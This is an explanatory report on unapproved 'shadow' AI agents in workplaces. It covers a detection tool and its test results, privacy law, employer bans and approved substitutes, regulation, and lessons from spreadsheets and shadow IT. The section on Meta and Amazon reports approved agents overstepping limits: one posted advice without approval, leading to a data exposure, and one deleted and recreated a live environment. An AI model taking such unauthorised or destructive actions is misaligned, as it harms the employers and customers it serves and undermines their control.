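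The tool covers only computers that the employer manages and has the right licenses for. It can block fewer agents than it can find. It could block only one of the seven agents on the August page for shadow AI, OpenClaw, and seven of the 23 in Nair's table.

CrowdStrike sells a similar service and says it repeatedly finds unapproved desktop applications, browser extensions, code packages, MCP servers and models in its work for customers. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the list shows how many places there are to look.

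### Nine classes of agent and six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis wanted to find agents that aren't on any list of products. They built Agent Detector, a free, open-source program for Windows, and tested it themselves. They began by sorting the agents and related software on company laptops into nine classes, and the traces these leave into six layers:

- **Identity:** the program's name, location and publisher.
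- **Running behavior:** what the program is doing now, including any other programs it has started.
- **Network:** which services it is connected to.
- **Installation:** records that someone installed it, including as an add-on to another program.
- **Configuration:** settings and folders, such as a list of MCP servers.
- **History:** traces of past use that Windows or the program keeps.

| Class | Examples | Layers where the evidence is usually strong |
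|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | All except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All except running behavior |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | All except running behavior |
| AI add-ons for code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six |
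| AI browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, AutoGen | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Running behavior, network |
| Supporting software | MCP servers, relays to a model | Running behavior, configuration |

The classes overlap. Claude Code can run inside a code editor and start several MCP servers, so one employee's setup can fall into three classes.

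On the same workstation, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers, while a short home-made Python agent left evidence in only two: a connection to a model provider and a command line it had opened. Both traces disappeared when the agent stopped. An inventory can find Claude Code weeks after anyone last used it, but it can find a home-made agent only while the agent is running.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

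Antivirus companies have long detected unknown malware by its behavior rather than its name. The same approach seems to suit home-made agents, which keep a connection open to an outside service and run commands, though plenty of ordinary software does this too. For example, npm, a standard tool for installing JavaScript packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs commands to set them up.

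Canale and Soulis turn this into a general argument. They describe a running program p by two sets of facts:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

- β(p) (beta) is its behavior: the programs it starts, and the number and timing of its connections.
- ι(p) (iota) is its identity: the names of the software and of the services it contacts.

Two programs, a and b, are "behavioral twins" if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). For example, a program might contact an outside service every five seconds and run a command each time. The program is an agent if the service is a language model, but ordinary automation if the service is PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A detector f that uses only β gives the same result for both, f(a) = f(b), so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags its twin.

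The argument is sound, but it covers only programs whose behavior is identical. A language model sends its answer a few characters at a time, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the answer ends. A detector that measured this timing might distinguish many real agents from real automation. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this, but they tested only simple rules.

Looking at identity alone doesn't work either, because a chat program and an agent may both contact the same model. Agent Detector therefore combines the two:

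1. It lists the programs that are running and the connections each has open.
2. It compares the other end of each connection with a catalog of 184 entries for AI services.
3. It marks every program, other than a web browser, that is connected to one of those services.
4. It checks whether a marked program has started a command line or an interpreter, a program that runs scripts.
5. If so, it reports a probable agent.

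Agent Detector also recognizes 39 known tools by name, and uses configuration, installation and history to find those that aren't running. It has separate rules for local models and MCP servers.

Step 4 would miss the clerk's script, because the script's tools read files and send email without opening a command line. Agent Detector would still pick up that Python had contacted a model provider, but with some providers it would rate that finding too uncertain to show the clerk a notice.

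### The test

The test used 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads on one laptop, Canale's own development machine. The researchers ran everything five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's.

The synthetic agents were scripts that behaved like agents without doing any real work. Most contacted a real model provider every five seconds with an invalid key, so the provider refused each request and charged nothing. They also kept a command line open and sent it a harmless command each time. Others used a local stand-in for a model, controlled a web browser or had an MCP server attached.

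The three AI components were a standalone MCP server, a process that loaded software for running models, and a script that contacted a model but had no tools. The main scores exclude them because they are not agents.

Three of the nine harmless workloads were behavioral twins, which ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted services without AI. Five were everyday programming jobs, such as installing a package with npm or downloading code. The ninth was a script that had inherited a setting for reaching a model but didn't use it. An earlier version of Agent Detector had misclassified it as an agent.

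Each workload ran for eight seconds before a 24-second observation period, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. The researchers compared Agent Detector with a detector that relied only on product names and with two rules based only on behavior. The narrower rule flagged any interpreter that had an encrypted web connection open and had started a command line, and the broader one flagged any program that did.

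Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of agents that the detector catches. The narrower rule caught 9 of the 12 agents and raised 4 false alarms, so its precision was 9/13 = 0.69 and its recall was 9/12 = 0.75. These are the results with an ordinary user's rights, where a detection counts if it happened in at least three of the five runs:

| Detector | Agents caught | False alarms | Precision (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
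|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product names only | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | Undefined | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
| Narrower behavior rule | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Broader behavior rule | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |

Both behavior rules falsely flagged all three twins and the npm installation. Among the laptop's own software, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer, the program that displays files and folders. The product-name detector scored zero because none of the synthetic agents was a product, though it found the real AI tools on the machine.

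### Why the perfect score is misleading

The intervals overlap, so the test is too small to prove that Agent Detector is better overall. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this, and give three reasons why these figures favor their tool more than any others in the paper.

Agent Detector caught two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. With administrator rights, it missed one of them every time, lowering its recall to 0.92.

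The researchers had also used some of the test cases to correct the tool. An earlier version missed all four agents whose providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, and it raised the false alarm about the inherited setting. The researchers fixed both problems and reran the same five cases, so those results show that the repairs worked, but not how the tool would handle new cases.

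The timing also favored Agent Detector, because each scan took place within seconds of an agent starting. In normal use, it scans once an hour. Agent Detector relies on the computer's short-lived record of internet name lookups to recognize a provider that shares its addresses. When the researchers left 12 such connections open for about six minutes and scanned them repeatedly, Agent Detector identified the provider in 168 of 288 scans, and in none after the first five minutes.

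The scoring was also generous in counting two agents as caught when Agent Detector had detected only their contact with a model, not their actions. If only "probable agent" findings counted, Agent Detector would have caught 10 of 12. It also flagged all three AI components. For an employer that cared only about agents, those would be false alarms, and precision would fall to 12/15, or 0.80.

The main result, that both behavior rules failed on the twins and the combined rule didn't, still holds. That failure was expected from the argument about twins. The more useful finding is that the behavior rules also misclassified a developer's ordinary npm installation.

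### What the detector misses

Agent Detector can miss agents that run only briefly, reach a model through a service missing from its catalog, or run in an isolated environment on the same computer. It doesn't cover agents that run entirely in the cloud or on an employee's own devices. An employee who tries to hide an agent can probably do so, and the researchers didn't design the tool for that case.

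Agents that employees aren't trying to hide can also escape detection because of when they run. The researchers scanned one synthetic agent 40 times at random moments. It contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection in between, as many real programs do. Agent Detector found it in 15 of the 40 scans, or 38%. If an agent like this worked all day, eight hourly scans would have about a 98% chance of catching it at least once, assuming each scan were independent.

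The clerk's script is much harder to catch. Suppose Agent Detector scans once an hour, and the script runs for six minutes each Monday, starting at a random point in the hour. Even if the script were visible for all six minutes, Agent Detector would have a one in ten chance of catching it each week, and about a 65% chance of catching it at least once in ten weeks.

The catalog also goes out of date. While writing the paper, the researchers found that it lacked some of one provider's addresses and that a folder they had treated as evidence of one tool now belonged to another as well. Someone has to keep updating it, much as antivirus companies update their lists of malware.

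### What would happen on 10,000 laptops

Most laptops in a company probably have no shadow agent, so even a modest rate of false alarms can swamp the correct ones. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops and 5% of them, or 500, have an agent. The narrower behavior rule performs as it did in the test:

- It catches 9/12 of the 500 agents, or 375.
- It raises false alarms on 4/9 of the other 9,500 laptops, or about 4,222.
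- Of the 4,597 alarms, 375 are correct, or about 8%.

In the test, 69% of this rule's alarms were correct. That share would be lower on the laptops, because agents made up more than half of the test cases but are on only one in twenty of the laptops. At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need about 380 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, to check them all, and would spend most of that time on employees who had done nothing wrong.

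The 8% is too high for a typical company, because the researchers chose the harmless cases to be hard. Three of the four false alarms came from twins they had built, and most office workers never install an npm package. If the rule instead raised false alarms on 2% of laptops, there would be 190 false alarms, and about two-thirds of all alarms would be correct. The rate among developers could be much higher, since a single npm installation at the wrong moment can set off the rule.

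Agent Detector raised no false alarms in nine cases, which gives a 95% interval of zero to about 34% for its true false-alarm rate. At 34%, it would raise more than 3,000 false alarms on these laptops, and only about one alarm in seven would be correct even if it caught every agent. The true rate is probably far lower, but nine cases are too few to show that. Canale and Soulis propose running the tool silently for a few weeks on a group of real employees' computers to measure the false alarms and get a first estimate of how many shadow agents there are.

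Malware detection faces a similar difficulty. CrowdStrike reports that agents now generate 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as people do. A lead is only a reason to investigate, and the figure doesn't show how many of the agents were unapproved or had done harm.

### Scanning employees' computers

A tool that finds agents also monitors the people who use them. Microsoft's scans "run silently on managed devices; end users are not notified or affected", according to deployment guidance that Canale and Soulis quote. Their own tool shows the employee a window that lists the detected tools, says which are approved and links to the company's AI policy. The employee has to tick a box to close it. The window returns after every scan while an unapproved agent remains, and the tool logs each acknowledgment.

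The notice helps well-meaning employees like the clerk, who may not know that a policy exists and can now ask for an approved alternative. It also makes a false alarm more disruptive, because it interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. People could soon dismiss an hourly window without reading it, like the permission requests that OpenClaw's users switched off. The notice also warns anyone who wants to hide an agent. Nobody has yet tested whether the notices change what employees do.

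Agent Detector collects relatively little. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or file contents, and it records that an API key exists but not the key itself. Over time, though, an hourly record of active tools shows when each employee works with an agent. Microsoft's page can show how much data an agent sends and receives if the employer has turned on another service. CrowdStrike goes further and treats employers' inability to see employees' prompts and the models' answers as a gap to close. Prompts would help an investigator establish whether customer data had leaked, but they may also contain an employee's questions about an illness or a dispute with a manager.

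The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers in the European Union to have a legal basis for this kind of monitoring. Canale and Soulis expect most employers to rely on their legitimate interest in securing their systems. Consent would rarely be valid because employees are seldom free to refuse. Ticking the box in the notice therefore shows that they received the information, not that they agreed. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks and need a different basis.

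The GDPR also requires employers to collect no more data than they need and to tell employees when they collect it. If monitoring is likely to put employees' rights at high risk, employers must first assess whether it is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that an hourly scan of every laptop needs such an assessment. Employers should also decide how long to keep the results and who can search them.

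French law is stricter, according to the same account. An employer must tell employees about a device before using it to collect personal information about them. Employers with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult the works council, which represents staff, before introducing a way to monitor employees' activity. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether something less intrusive would work.

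These rules don't prohibit a scan that runs without showing a window if the employer has explained it in advance, but they make it hard to justify secretly scanning a French workforce to count its shadow agents. Leaving names out of the count may not avoid the problem, because a laptop usually has one user. Canale and Soulis therefore recommend treating even a list of tools by device as personal data.

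## How employers and regulators have responded

Employers that find shadow agents have forbidden them, replaced them with approved tools, registered them under named owners, restricted their access, or moved them somewhere they can do little damage. There is very little evidence about whether unapproved use fell afterwards. Most claims about what works are based on surveys and vendors' case studies.

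### Samsung's ban and its reversal

Samsung Electronics introduced the best-known ban in 2023. It had recently allowed staff to use ChatGPT, and within about twenty days three engineers had entered semiconductor source code, defect-detection algorithms and the transcript of a confidential meeting into it, according to *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026). *Shadow AI explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, presents the leak as a case of shadow AI. The label only partly fits, because Samsung had allowed the engineers to use ChatGPT, though presumably not with trade secrets.

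*Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) reports that at the end of April, Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools in its Device eXperience (DX) division, which handles phones and home appliances. The engineers behind the leaks worked on semiconductors, so it is unclear whether notice of the ban reached them. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) describes a ban on Samsung Electronics employees generally and a memo warning that violators could be fired. Samsung soon clarified that the ban was temporary and promised to create its own tools for translating and summarizing documents.

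Samsung then encouraged staff to use its in-house AI platform, Gauss, and restricted outside services, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026). But in June 2026, after a pilot with about 2,500 employees, its DX division introduced ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea, and all DX employees worldwide, would get ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex.

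Samsung went from banning chatbots to giving employees Codex, an AI agent, in about three years. OpenAI suggests that non-technical staff use Codex to build internal tools and automated workflows. An accounts clerk at Samsung could now use the approved platform to build an invoice agent, and Samsung would have to decide whether its approval of the platform also covers the clerk's agent.

Samsung's experience does not show that reactive bans fail, although Vectra AI draws that conclusion from it. Samsung called the ban temporary within days, and none of these accounts covers how many employees obeyed it or whether the leaks stopped. The company may have lifted it simply because the tools had become more useful and business versions offered better data protection.

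People who argue that bans fail usually cite a survey by the software company Software AG. TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*, an opinion piece by a manager at the company Resilience, reports that 46% of employees would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban. Vectra AI's summary presents this as observed behavior, stating that nearly half of employees "continue using personal AI accounts after a ban", although the same page later says that they "would continue".

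Survey respondents risked nothing by saying they would defy a ban, whereas Samsung's employees could lose their jobs for defying one. Even if the survey answers are accurate, 54% of respondents did not say they would continue despite a ban, so a ban might prevent much of the use. It is also unclear how much the bans on OpenClaw reduced its use, because nobody has published counts from before and after a ban.

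### Approved tools and the 89% claim

Supporters of approved tools often say that providing them cuts unauthorized AI use by 89%. Vectra AI presents this figure in three ways. In one passage, it says a single unnamed healthcare system achieved the reduction and also saved each clinician 32 minutes a day. In another, it says "healthcare organizations" did. In a third, it says as a general rule that unauthorized use drops 89% when approved tools are provided, and credits the trade publication Healthcare Brew (2026).

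TechRadar's version is closest to the first. It describes one healthcare system that replaced a ban with approved tools, but doesn't name the system or cite a source.

No source for the 89% reduction has turned up in Healthcare Brew so far either. *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026), from its sister publication IT Brew, covers a survey of more than 500 healthcare workers by the software provider Wolters Kluwer. In it, 17% admitted using unauthorized AI at work, and two in five had encountered such a tool without using it. These add up to the 57% that Vectra AI reports as having "encountered or used" unauthorized tools, so IT Brew and Vectra AI are very probably describing the same survey. IT Brew's story doesn't include the 89% figure, and a survey taken at one time couldn't have produced it, because a reduction needs a measurement before and after.

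Vectra AI may have meant a different article. But until somebody names the healthcare system and explains what it counted, the reported 89% fall is an anecdote about one organization. Even if the fall was real, it could mean several things. For example, if the healthcare system counted visits to unapproved websites on its own network, a doctor who switched to a personal phone would have added to the fall.

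Aona, a company that sells AI controls, gives a measure for a similar claim. Its case study, *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%*, reports that an anonymous customer recorded 92.8% fewer prompts outside the approved tool after 30 days. But Aona's product blocked unapproved tools as well as guiding staff to Microsoft Copilot, so the result doesn't show how much the approved tool achieved and is arguably better evidence for blocking. Aona's software includes a browser extension, which would be a poor way to count requests from a script like the clerk's.

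There is still good reason to think that approved substitutes help. A third of respondents to the Wolters Kluwer survey said their workplace lacked the approved tools they wanted. Jessica Lamb, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told IT Brew that unapproved AI had become "much less of a problem" as healthcare organizations provided their own models and clearer rules. This was her impression of her clients, but the Australian infrastructure managers also said that approved alternatives reduced unapproved use without ending it.

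An approved substitute has to do the same job as the shadow agent it replaces. The clerk built an agent to avoid opening 140 invoices. If the employer approves only a chatbot, which would help the clerk write a more polite reminder, the clerk still has a reason to keep the agent.

### A model that starts from the failure of bans

Bello and Hastings make a more formal argument against relying on bans. They built a mathematical model of "bring your own AI", in which employees use personal accounts with services such as ChatGPT for work. They score five levels of governance, from prohibition to "optimized", by how many of seven kinds of security control are active at each. These controls include blocking particular websites and stopping confidential text from leaving the company.

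The part of the model that matters most here uses two formulas:

T = active kinds of control / 7

G = G₀ × (1 − 0.9 × T)

- T is the organization's technical coverage, from 0 to 1.
- G is the "framework gap", the share of the risks that existing AI guidelines leave without enforceable protection when employees use personal accounts.
- G₀ is the gap when no controls are active, about 0.77. It rests on an assumption that only a quarter of the guidelines' nominal coverage is enforceable on an account the employee owns.

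At the prohibition level no controls are active, so T is 0 and the gap stays at 0.77. The gap falls to about 0.47 with three kinds of control, as at the middle level, and to about 0.08 with all seven.

Bello and Hastings define the baseline in their model as a written ban without technical controls, so their conclusion that prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline follows from the definition. Their formulas also leave out employee behavior, so a ban that everyone obeyed would score the same as one that everyone ignored. When they varied their assumptions, the gap always shrank as controls increased, but they acknowledge that the model's structure guarantees this.

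They also say clearly that the model is not empirical and that some of its parameters are assumptions. Canale and Soulis nevertheless cite it to support the claim that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem. That claim may well be true, but this model can't be evidence for it.

Even in the model, a ban would do better if the employer enforced it by blocking websites, because one active control gives T = 1/7 and a gap of about 0.67. The real comparison is therefore between written rules and technical controls, and an employer can combine a ban with either. The model covers personal accounts in general, and nobody has adapted its numbers to agents that act on company systems.

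Bello and Hastings make a better argument without the formulas, which is that banning a tool doesn't remove an employee's reason for wanting it. Without a usable alternative, a ban therefore tends to turn visible use into hidden use. That fits what employees and managers say about their motives, but someone still needs to measure what staff do after a ban.

### Owners, permissions and places to experiment

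Registration makes a particular person responsible for an agent. If the clerk had built the invoice agent on a platform that Microsoft's Agent 365 registry covers, the employer could have noticed when the clerk moved to purchasing and asked someone in accounts to take over the agent. The registry contains 50 million agents, so employers can register them in large numbers, but that figure isn't evidence that owners check their agents or that registered agents cause less harm.

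A register also depends on employees to report their agents when the platform doesn't record them automatically. An employer that wants a clerk to register a script has to make registration easy and avoid punishing the clerk for writing it. If approval takes three months, the clerk probably won't register it.

**Limits on permissions** work even on agents that nobody has registered. For example, Google's setting for blocking outside apps could have prevented the broad grant of access in the Vercel breach. But the setting blocks only outside apps, so it would not have stopped the clerk's script, which used the clerk's existing login.

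Bello and Hastings report that in 2026 an employee at CB Financial Services, the owner of a US community bank, used a personal device and account to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. The company treated the leak as material and disclosed it to the Securities and Exchange Commission in May. It then blocked unapproved AI websites and tightened access to data.

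Blocking websites on the bank's network wouldn't stop an employee from uploading data over their own phone connection. Tighter access to data is probably the more useful change, since employees can't upload records they never obtained. But some staff need those records for their work, so the bank would also have to control how data leaves its systems. The absence of a second leak doesn't prove much, because the bank's measures are recent and leaks of this kind are rare.

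The remaining response is to give employees **a separate place to experiment**. Valere, for example, tested OpenClaw on an old computer, where an agent could have deleted every file without harming a client. But a test without real data and accounts may not show how the agent behaves with them.

Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, built secure internal access to language models so that clinicians and researchers could experiment with protected health information. Researchers there have used it to build an agent that summarizes decades of a new patient's medical records. This shows that secure internal access can lead to useful agents, but not whether staff stopped using unapproved ones. An agent that works well in a test also needs a review before clinicians rely on it. Without one, they would be using an unapproved agent, even though it runs on a secure platform.

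### Approved agents at Meta and Amazon

Replacing or registering shadow agents reduces harm only if approved agents are safer. Two reports from 2026 show that approval doesn't make them safe.

Meta confirmed to Axios that an in-house agent had posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval (*Welcome to the AI agent arms race*). Axios, citing The Information, reports that another employee acted on the advice, and the resulting security incident exposed confidential company and customer data to staff. Meta says nothing suggests that anyone looked at the data.

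Limits on the agent's access to data might not have prevented this, because the agent only had to post a message, and a person with more access then followed its advice. Meta could have required a human to approve each post, and the second employee could have checked the advice first. A home-made agent that gives a colleague bad advice could cause the same kind of incident, but investigators might take longer to trace the advice.

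The other report concerns a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to the Financial Times, as Axios summarizes it, someone misconfigured the permissions of Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, and the agent caused the outage by deleting and recreating a live environment.

Amazon publicly disputed the Financial Times' account in February. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one region. The phrase "a 13-hour AWS outage" suggests a much larger event than the one Amazon described. The company said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

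Excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, as Amazon says, but an agent can also choose to delete an environment to finish a task, even if nobody programmed that step. Giving an agent an experienced engineer's permissions is therefore riskier than it looks, because the permissions don't give it the engineer's judgment.

These incidents can't show whether approved agents fail more or less often than shadow agents, because nobody has counted how many of either kind are running or how many incidents each causes. Reporters are also more likely to hear about an incident involving an approved agent, since the employer knows the agent was involved. An approved agent may have access to live systems that an employee's private script could not reach, so it can do more damage when it fails. The main advantage of approval is that the employer can set limits in advance and knows what to switch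 off.

### Which rules require an employer to know its agents

Of the main relevant rules and official frameworks, only the policy for US federal agencies directly requires organizations to list their uses of AI. The others only imply the need for a list, because each includes a duty or recommendation that an employer can't meet without one.

| Rule or framework | Who has to follow it | What the employer has to know |
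|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Organizations that use AI in the European Union | Its high-risk uses, in practice; there is no general duty to list every agent |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Which person or department is responsible for each agent |
| NIST's frameworks and agent projects | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires them | Its AI systems, through an inventory |
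| US federal AI policy | Most federal agencies | Its AI uses, through an annual inventory |

**The EU AI Act** places duties on "deployers", meaning organizations that use an AI system under their authority. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring and decisions about people's credit. The clerk's invoice reminders would not normally count as high-risk. But if a recruiter at the same company built an agent to rank job applicants, the employer would have to assign a competent person to oversee the agent, monitor how it works, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses AI to help make decisions about them.

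An employer can't do any of this for an agent it doesn't know about. The argument that the agent was never under the employer's authority looks weak if a recruiter used it on the company's applications during working hours. The Act doesn't excuse a deployer just because it failed to look for such agents. For a large company, the fine for breaking the deployer duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but regulators have to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent.

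The recruiter could also make the employer a provider, the Act's term for an organization that develops an AI system or puts it into service under its own name. Providers have heavier duties. The Act can treat an organization as a provider if it repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. A small script that calls a commercial model might do this without the legal department's knowledge.

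The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Canale and Soulis cite Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Under the political agreement behind that amendment, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Vectra AI's guide, like many others, still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. It also gives a maximum fine of 6% of turnover, which comes from the European Commission's 2021 draft of the law.

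Some of the EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, including one on using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A manager who builds an agent to judge the team's mood from video calls could put the company in breach.

The GDPR is more relevant to the clerk. Invoices and customer emails often contain personal data, and an employer needs a contract with any outside company that processes such data on its behalf. The clerk's private account with a model provider doesn't give the employer that contract. The employer could therefore be breaking data protection law every Monday even if the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply. American healthcare has a similar problem. Bello and Hastings note that providers of consumer AI tools generally don't sign the agreements that federal privacy law requires for patient data.

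In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises organizations to assess the risks before deploying agents, limit the tools and data each agent can use, and require human approval at important points. It also recommends giving each agent an identity that the organization can trace to a responsible person or department.

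The clerk's script does not meet that last recommendation because it acts under the clerk's own name. The framework is voluntary, so an employer faces no penalty under it for an agent the employer doesn't know about, though laws still apply. An employer that claims to follow the framework would have trouble showing that it had limited an agent nobody had assessed.

Since 2023, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has recommended that organizations keep an inventory of their AI systems and set aside enough resources to maintain it. Bello and Hastings point out that the framework assumes the organization controls its AI. That assumption doesn't hold when an employee uses a private account, and the framework doesn't explain how to manage a system that the organization can't see.

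In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity center published a concept paper on how companies could identify agents, decide what they may do and record their actions. That month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched an initiative to develop standards for agents. Such standards could let a mail server distinguish an agent from the person it works for, which would make approved agents much easier to audit. They won't help a company find a clerk's unapproved script unless its systems start rejecting software that lacks an agent identity. Even then, a script that signs in as the clerk could get past the check.

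**US federal agencies** have the most direct duty. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires them to inventory their AI uses at least once a year and publish the results, with exceptions that include the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about people's access to government benefits, agencies must also test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. They must stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet these requirements, unless they grant a waiver.

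The inventory lists uses, so one entry may cover many agents that do the same job. An agency compiles it from what its offices report. If a benefits officer has privately built an agent to sort claims, the agency will unknowingly publish an incomplete list, and nobody will test the agent or order the officer to stop using it until someone finds it.

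## What spreadsheets and shadow IT predict about shadow agents

Nobody has followed a group of shadow agents from when employees built them until they stopped running, but researchers have studied spreadsheets for more than thirty years and shadow IT for about twenty. Employees build or choose both for themselves, mostly for ordinary work, so the history of these tools gives some idea of what will happen to shadow agents.

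### How often spreadsheets are wrong

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that 967 people working alone in 14 laboratory studies made errors in an average of 3.9% of spreadsheet cells. Professional programmers make errors at a similar rate, with faults in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines across four large collections of code inspections.

These small rates add up, because a result usually depends on many cells. If every cell has the same chance of an error, independent of the others, the chance of at least one error behind a result is:

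P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

- e is the share of cells with an error.
- n is the number of cells that the result depends on.

At Panko's cell error rate of 3.9%, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of depending on at least one wrong cell, and a result that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance. Even at a rate of 1%, the chance with 100 cells is 63%. The formula somewhat overstates the risk of a wrong result, because it includes errors that don't change the result.

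Audits that spent several days on each file found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets that organizations were using. An earlier review, Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), reports errors in only 24% of 367 files, but most of the older audits it covers used methods unlikely to catch most errors. The 94% may be too high for ordinary spreadsheets, since most of the 85 files came from commercial auditors, whose clients probably sent them large and important models.

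Powell, Baker and Lawson, of Dartmouth College, inspected 50 working spreadsheets and found fewer errors, in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. They may have missed some, because they spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each file, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010). They also couldn't question the people who had built the files, so they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula. But in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008), Powell, Baker and Lawson warn against assuming that laboratory error rates apply to working files, because the conditions differ.

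Powell, Lawson and Baker then did a smaller study, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), that measured how much the errors mattered. They examined 25 files from five organizations and discussed every suspected error with the file's developer. The developers confirmed 117 errors. Nine files had none, while two files from one organization had 66 between them.

Of the 117 errors, 47 changed nothing, often because the wrong cell happened to contain the same number as the right one. Only 19, about one in six, clearly changed a result by 10% or more. The largest error was over $100 million.

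Most errors are therefore minor, but a file can still contain a serious one. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (Panko and Ordway, 2008) reports that two heads of spreadsheet-auditing businesses suggested that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper" error. But in an audit by the accounting firm Coopers and Lybrand, 91% of 23 files had a bottom-line figure that was off by at least 5%. An accountant's large financial model may well have a serious error somewhere.

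Organizations did not reliably take more care with spreadsheets when more was at stake. The best ones Powell and colleagues saw included a staffing schedule for a medical practice, in which a mistake might give someone two shifts in a row. Meanwhile, a financial firm calculated tax liabilities in the billions with spreadsheets the researchers found hard to understand and prone to error.

Inspecting spreadsheets catches fewer errors than people expect. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors. Panko also describes a test with experienced developers in which half of the 14 errors were each found by fewer than 40% of the developers.

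### What became of shadow IT

Shadow IT research rarely counts faults, but it covers causes and consequences well. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 studies. Shortcomings in the official systems were among the most common explanations, appearing in 41% of the studies. A third mentioned higher productivity, and a third mentioned security or privacy risks. These percentages show how often researchers mentioned each cause or consequence, not how often it occurred.

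Two studies in the review give mixed support to the usual advice to train staff and offer better tools. In one, 80% of employees who broke IT standards didn't know they were doing so, which suggests that telling people the rules would help. In the other, people who used shadow systems found the official system as useful as other people did, so improving it might not stop them from using shadow systems.

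In *Leaving the Shadow*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020) traced what happened to 27 shadow systems after they were discovered at 17 organizations headquartered in Germany or Switzerland. They conducted 35 interviews with managers, developers, users and consultants, mostly in 2015 and 2016.

| What happened | Systems | Typical circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| The organization dropped the system | 4 | Technical problems, dependence on particular people or suppliers, and a minor task |
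| The organization replaced it | 11 | Similar problems, but an important task |
| The IT department took it over | 4 | A sound, widely used system and strict IT rules |
| The business unit kept it, now openly | 8 | A sound system, an important task and relaxed IT rules |

The organizations stopped using 15 of the 27 systems, but they abandoned the task without a replacement in only four cases. Widely used systems were especially likely to last. The organizations stopped using only two of the eight.

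The sample probably overrepresents important systems. The researchers asked interviewees for cases they considered critical or revealing, and could study only systems that people were willing to discuss. If an employee quietly deleted a private database after a month, the researchers would not have heard about it.

### Attempts at control since the 1980s

Employers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when personal computers let departments build applications without the central computing staff. In 1987, Munro, Huff and Moore sorted employers' strategies by how strongly they encouraged end-user computing and how tightly they controlled it. An employer could do neither (laissez-faire), control without encouraging (containment), encourage without much control (acceleration), or do both (controlled growth). Many companies also opened "information centers", where staff could get training, approved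 software and help with company data.

Samsung went from banning chatbots to using Codex company-wide, which is roughly a move from containment to controlled growth. The four strategies describe what employers did, but they don't show which one led to fewer errors.

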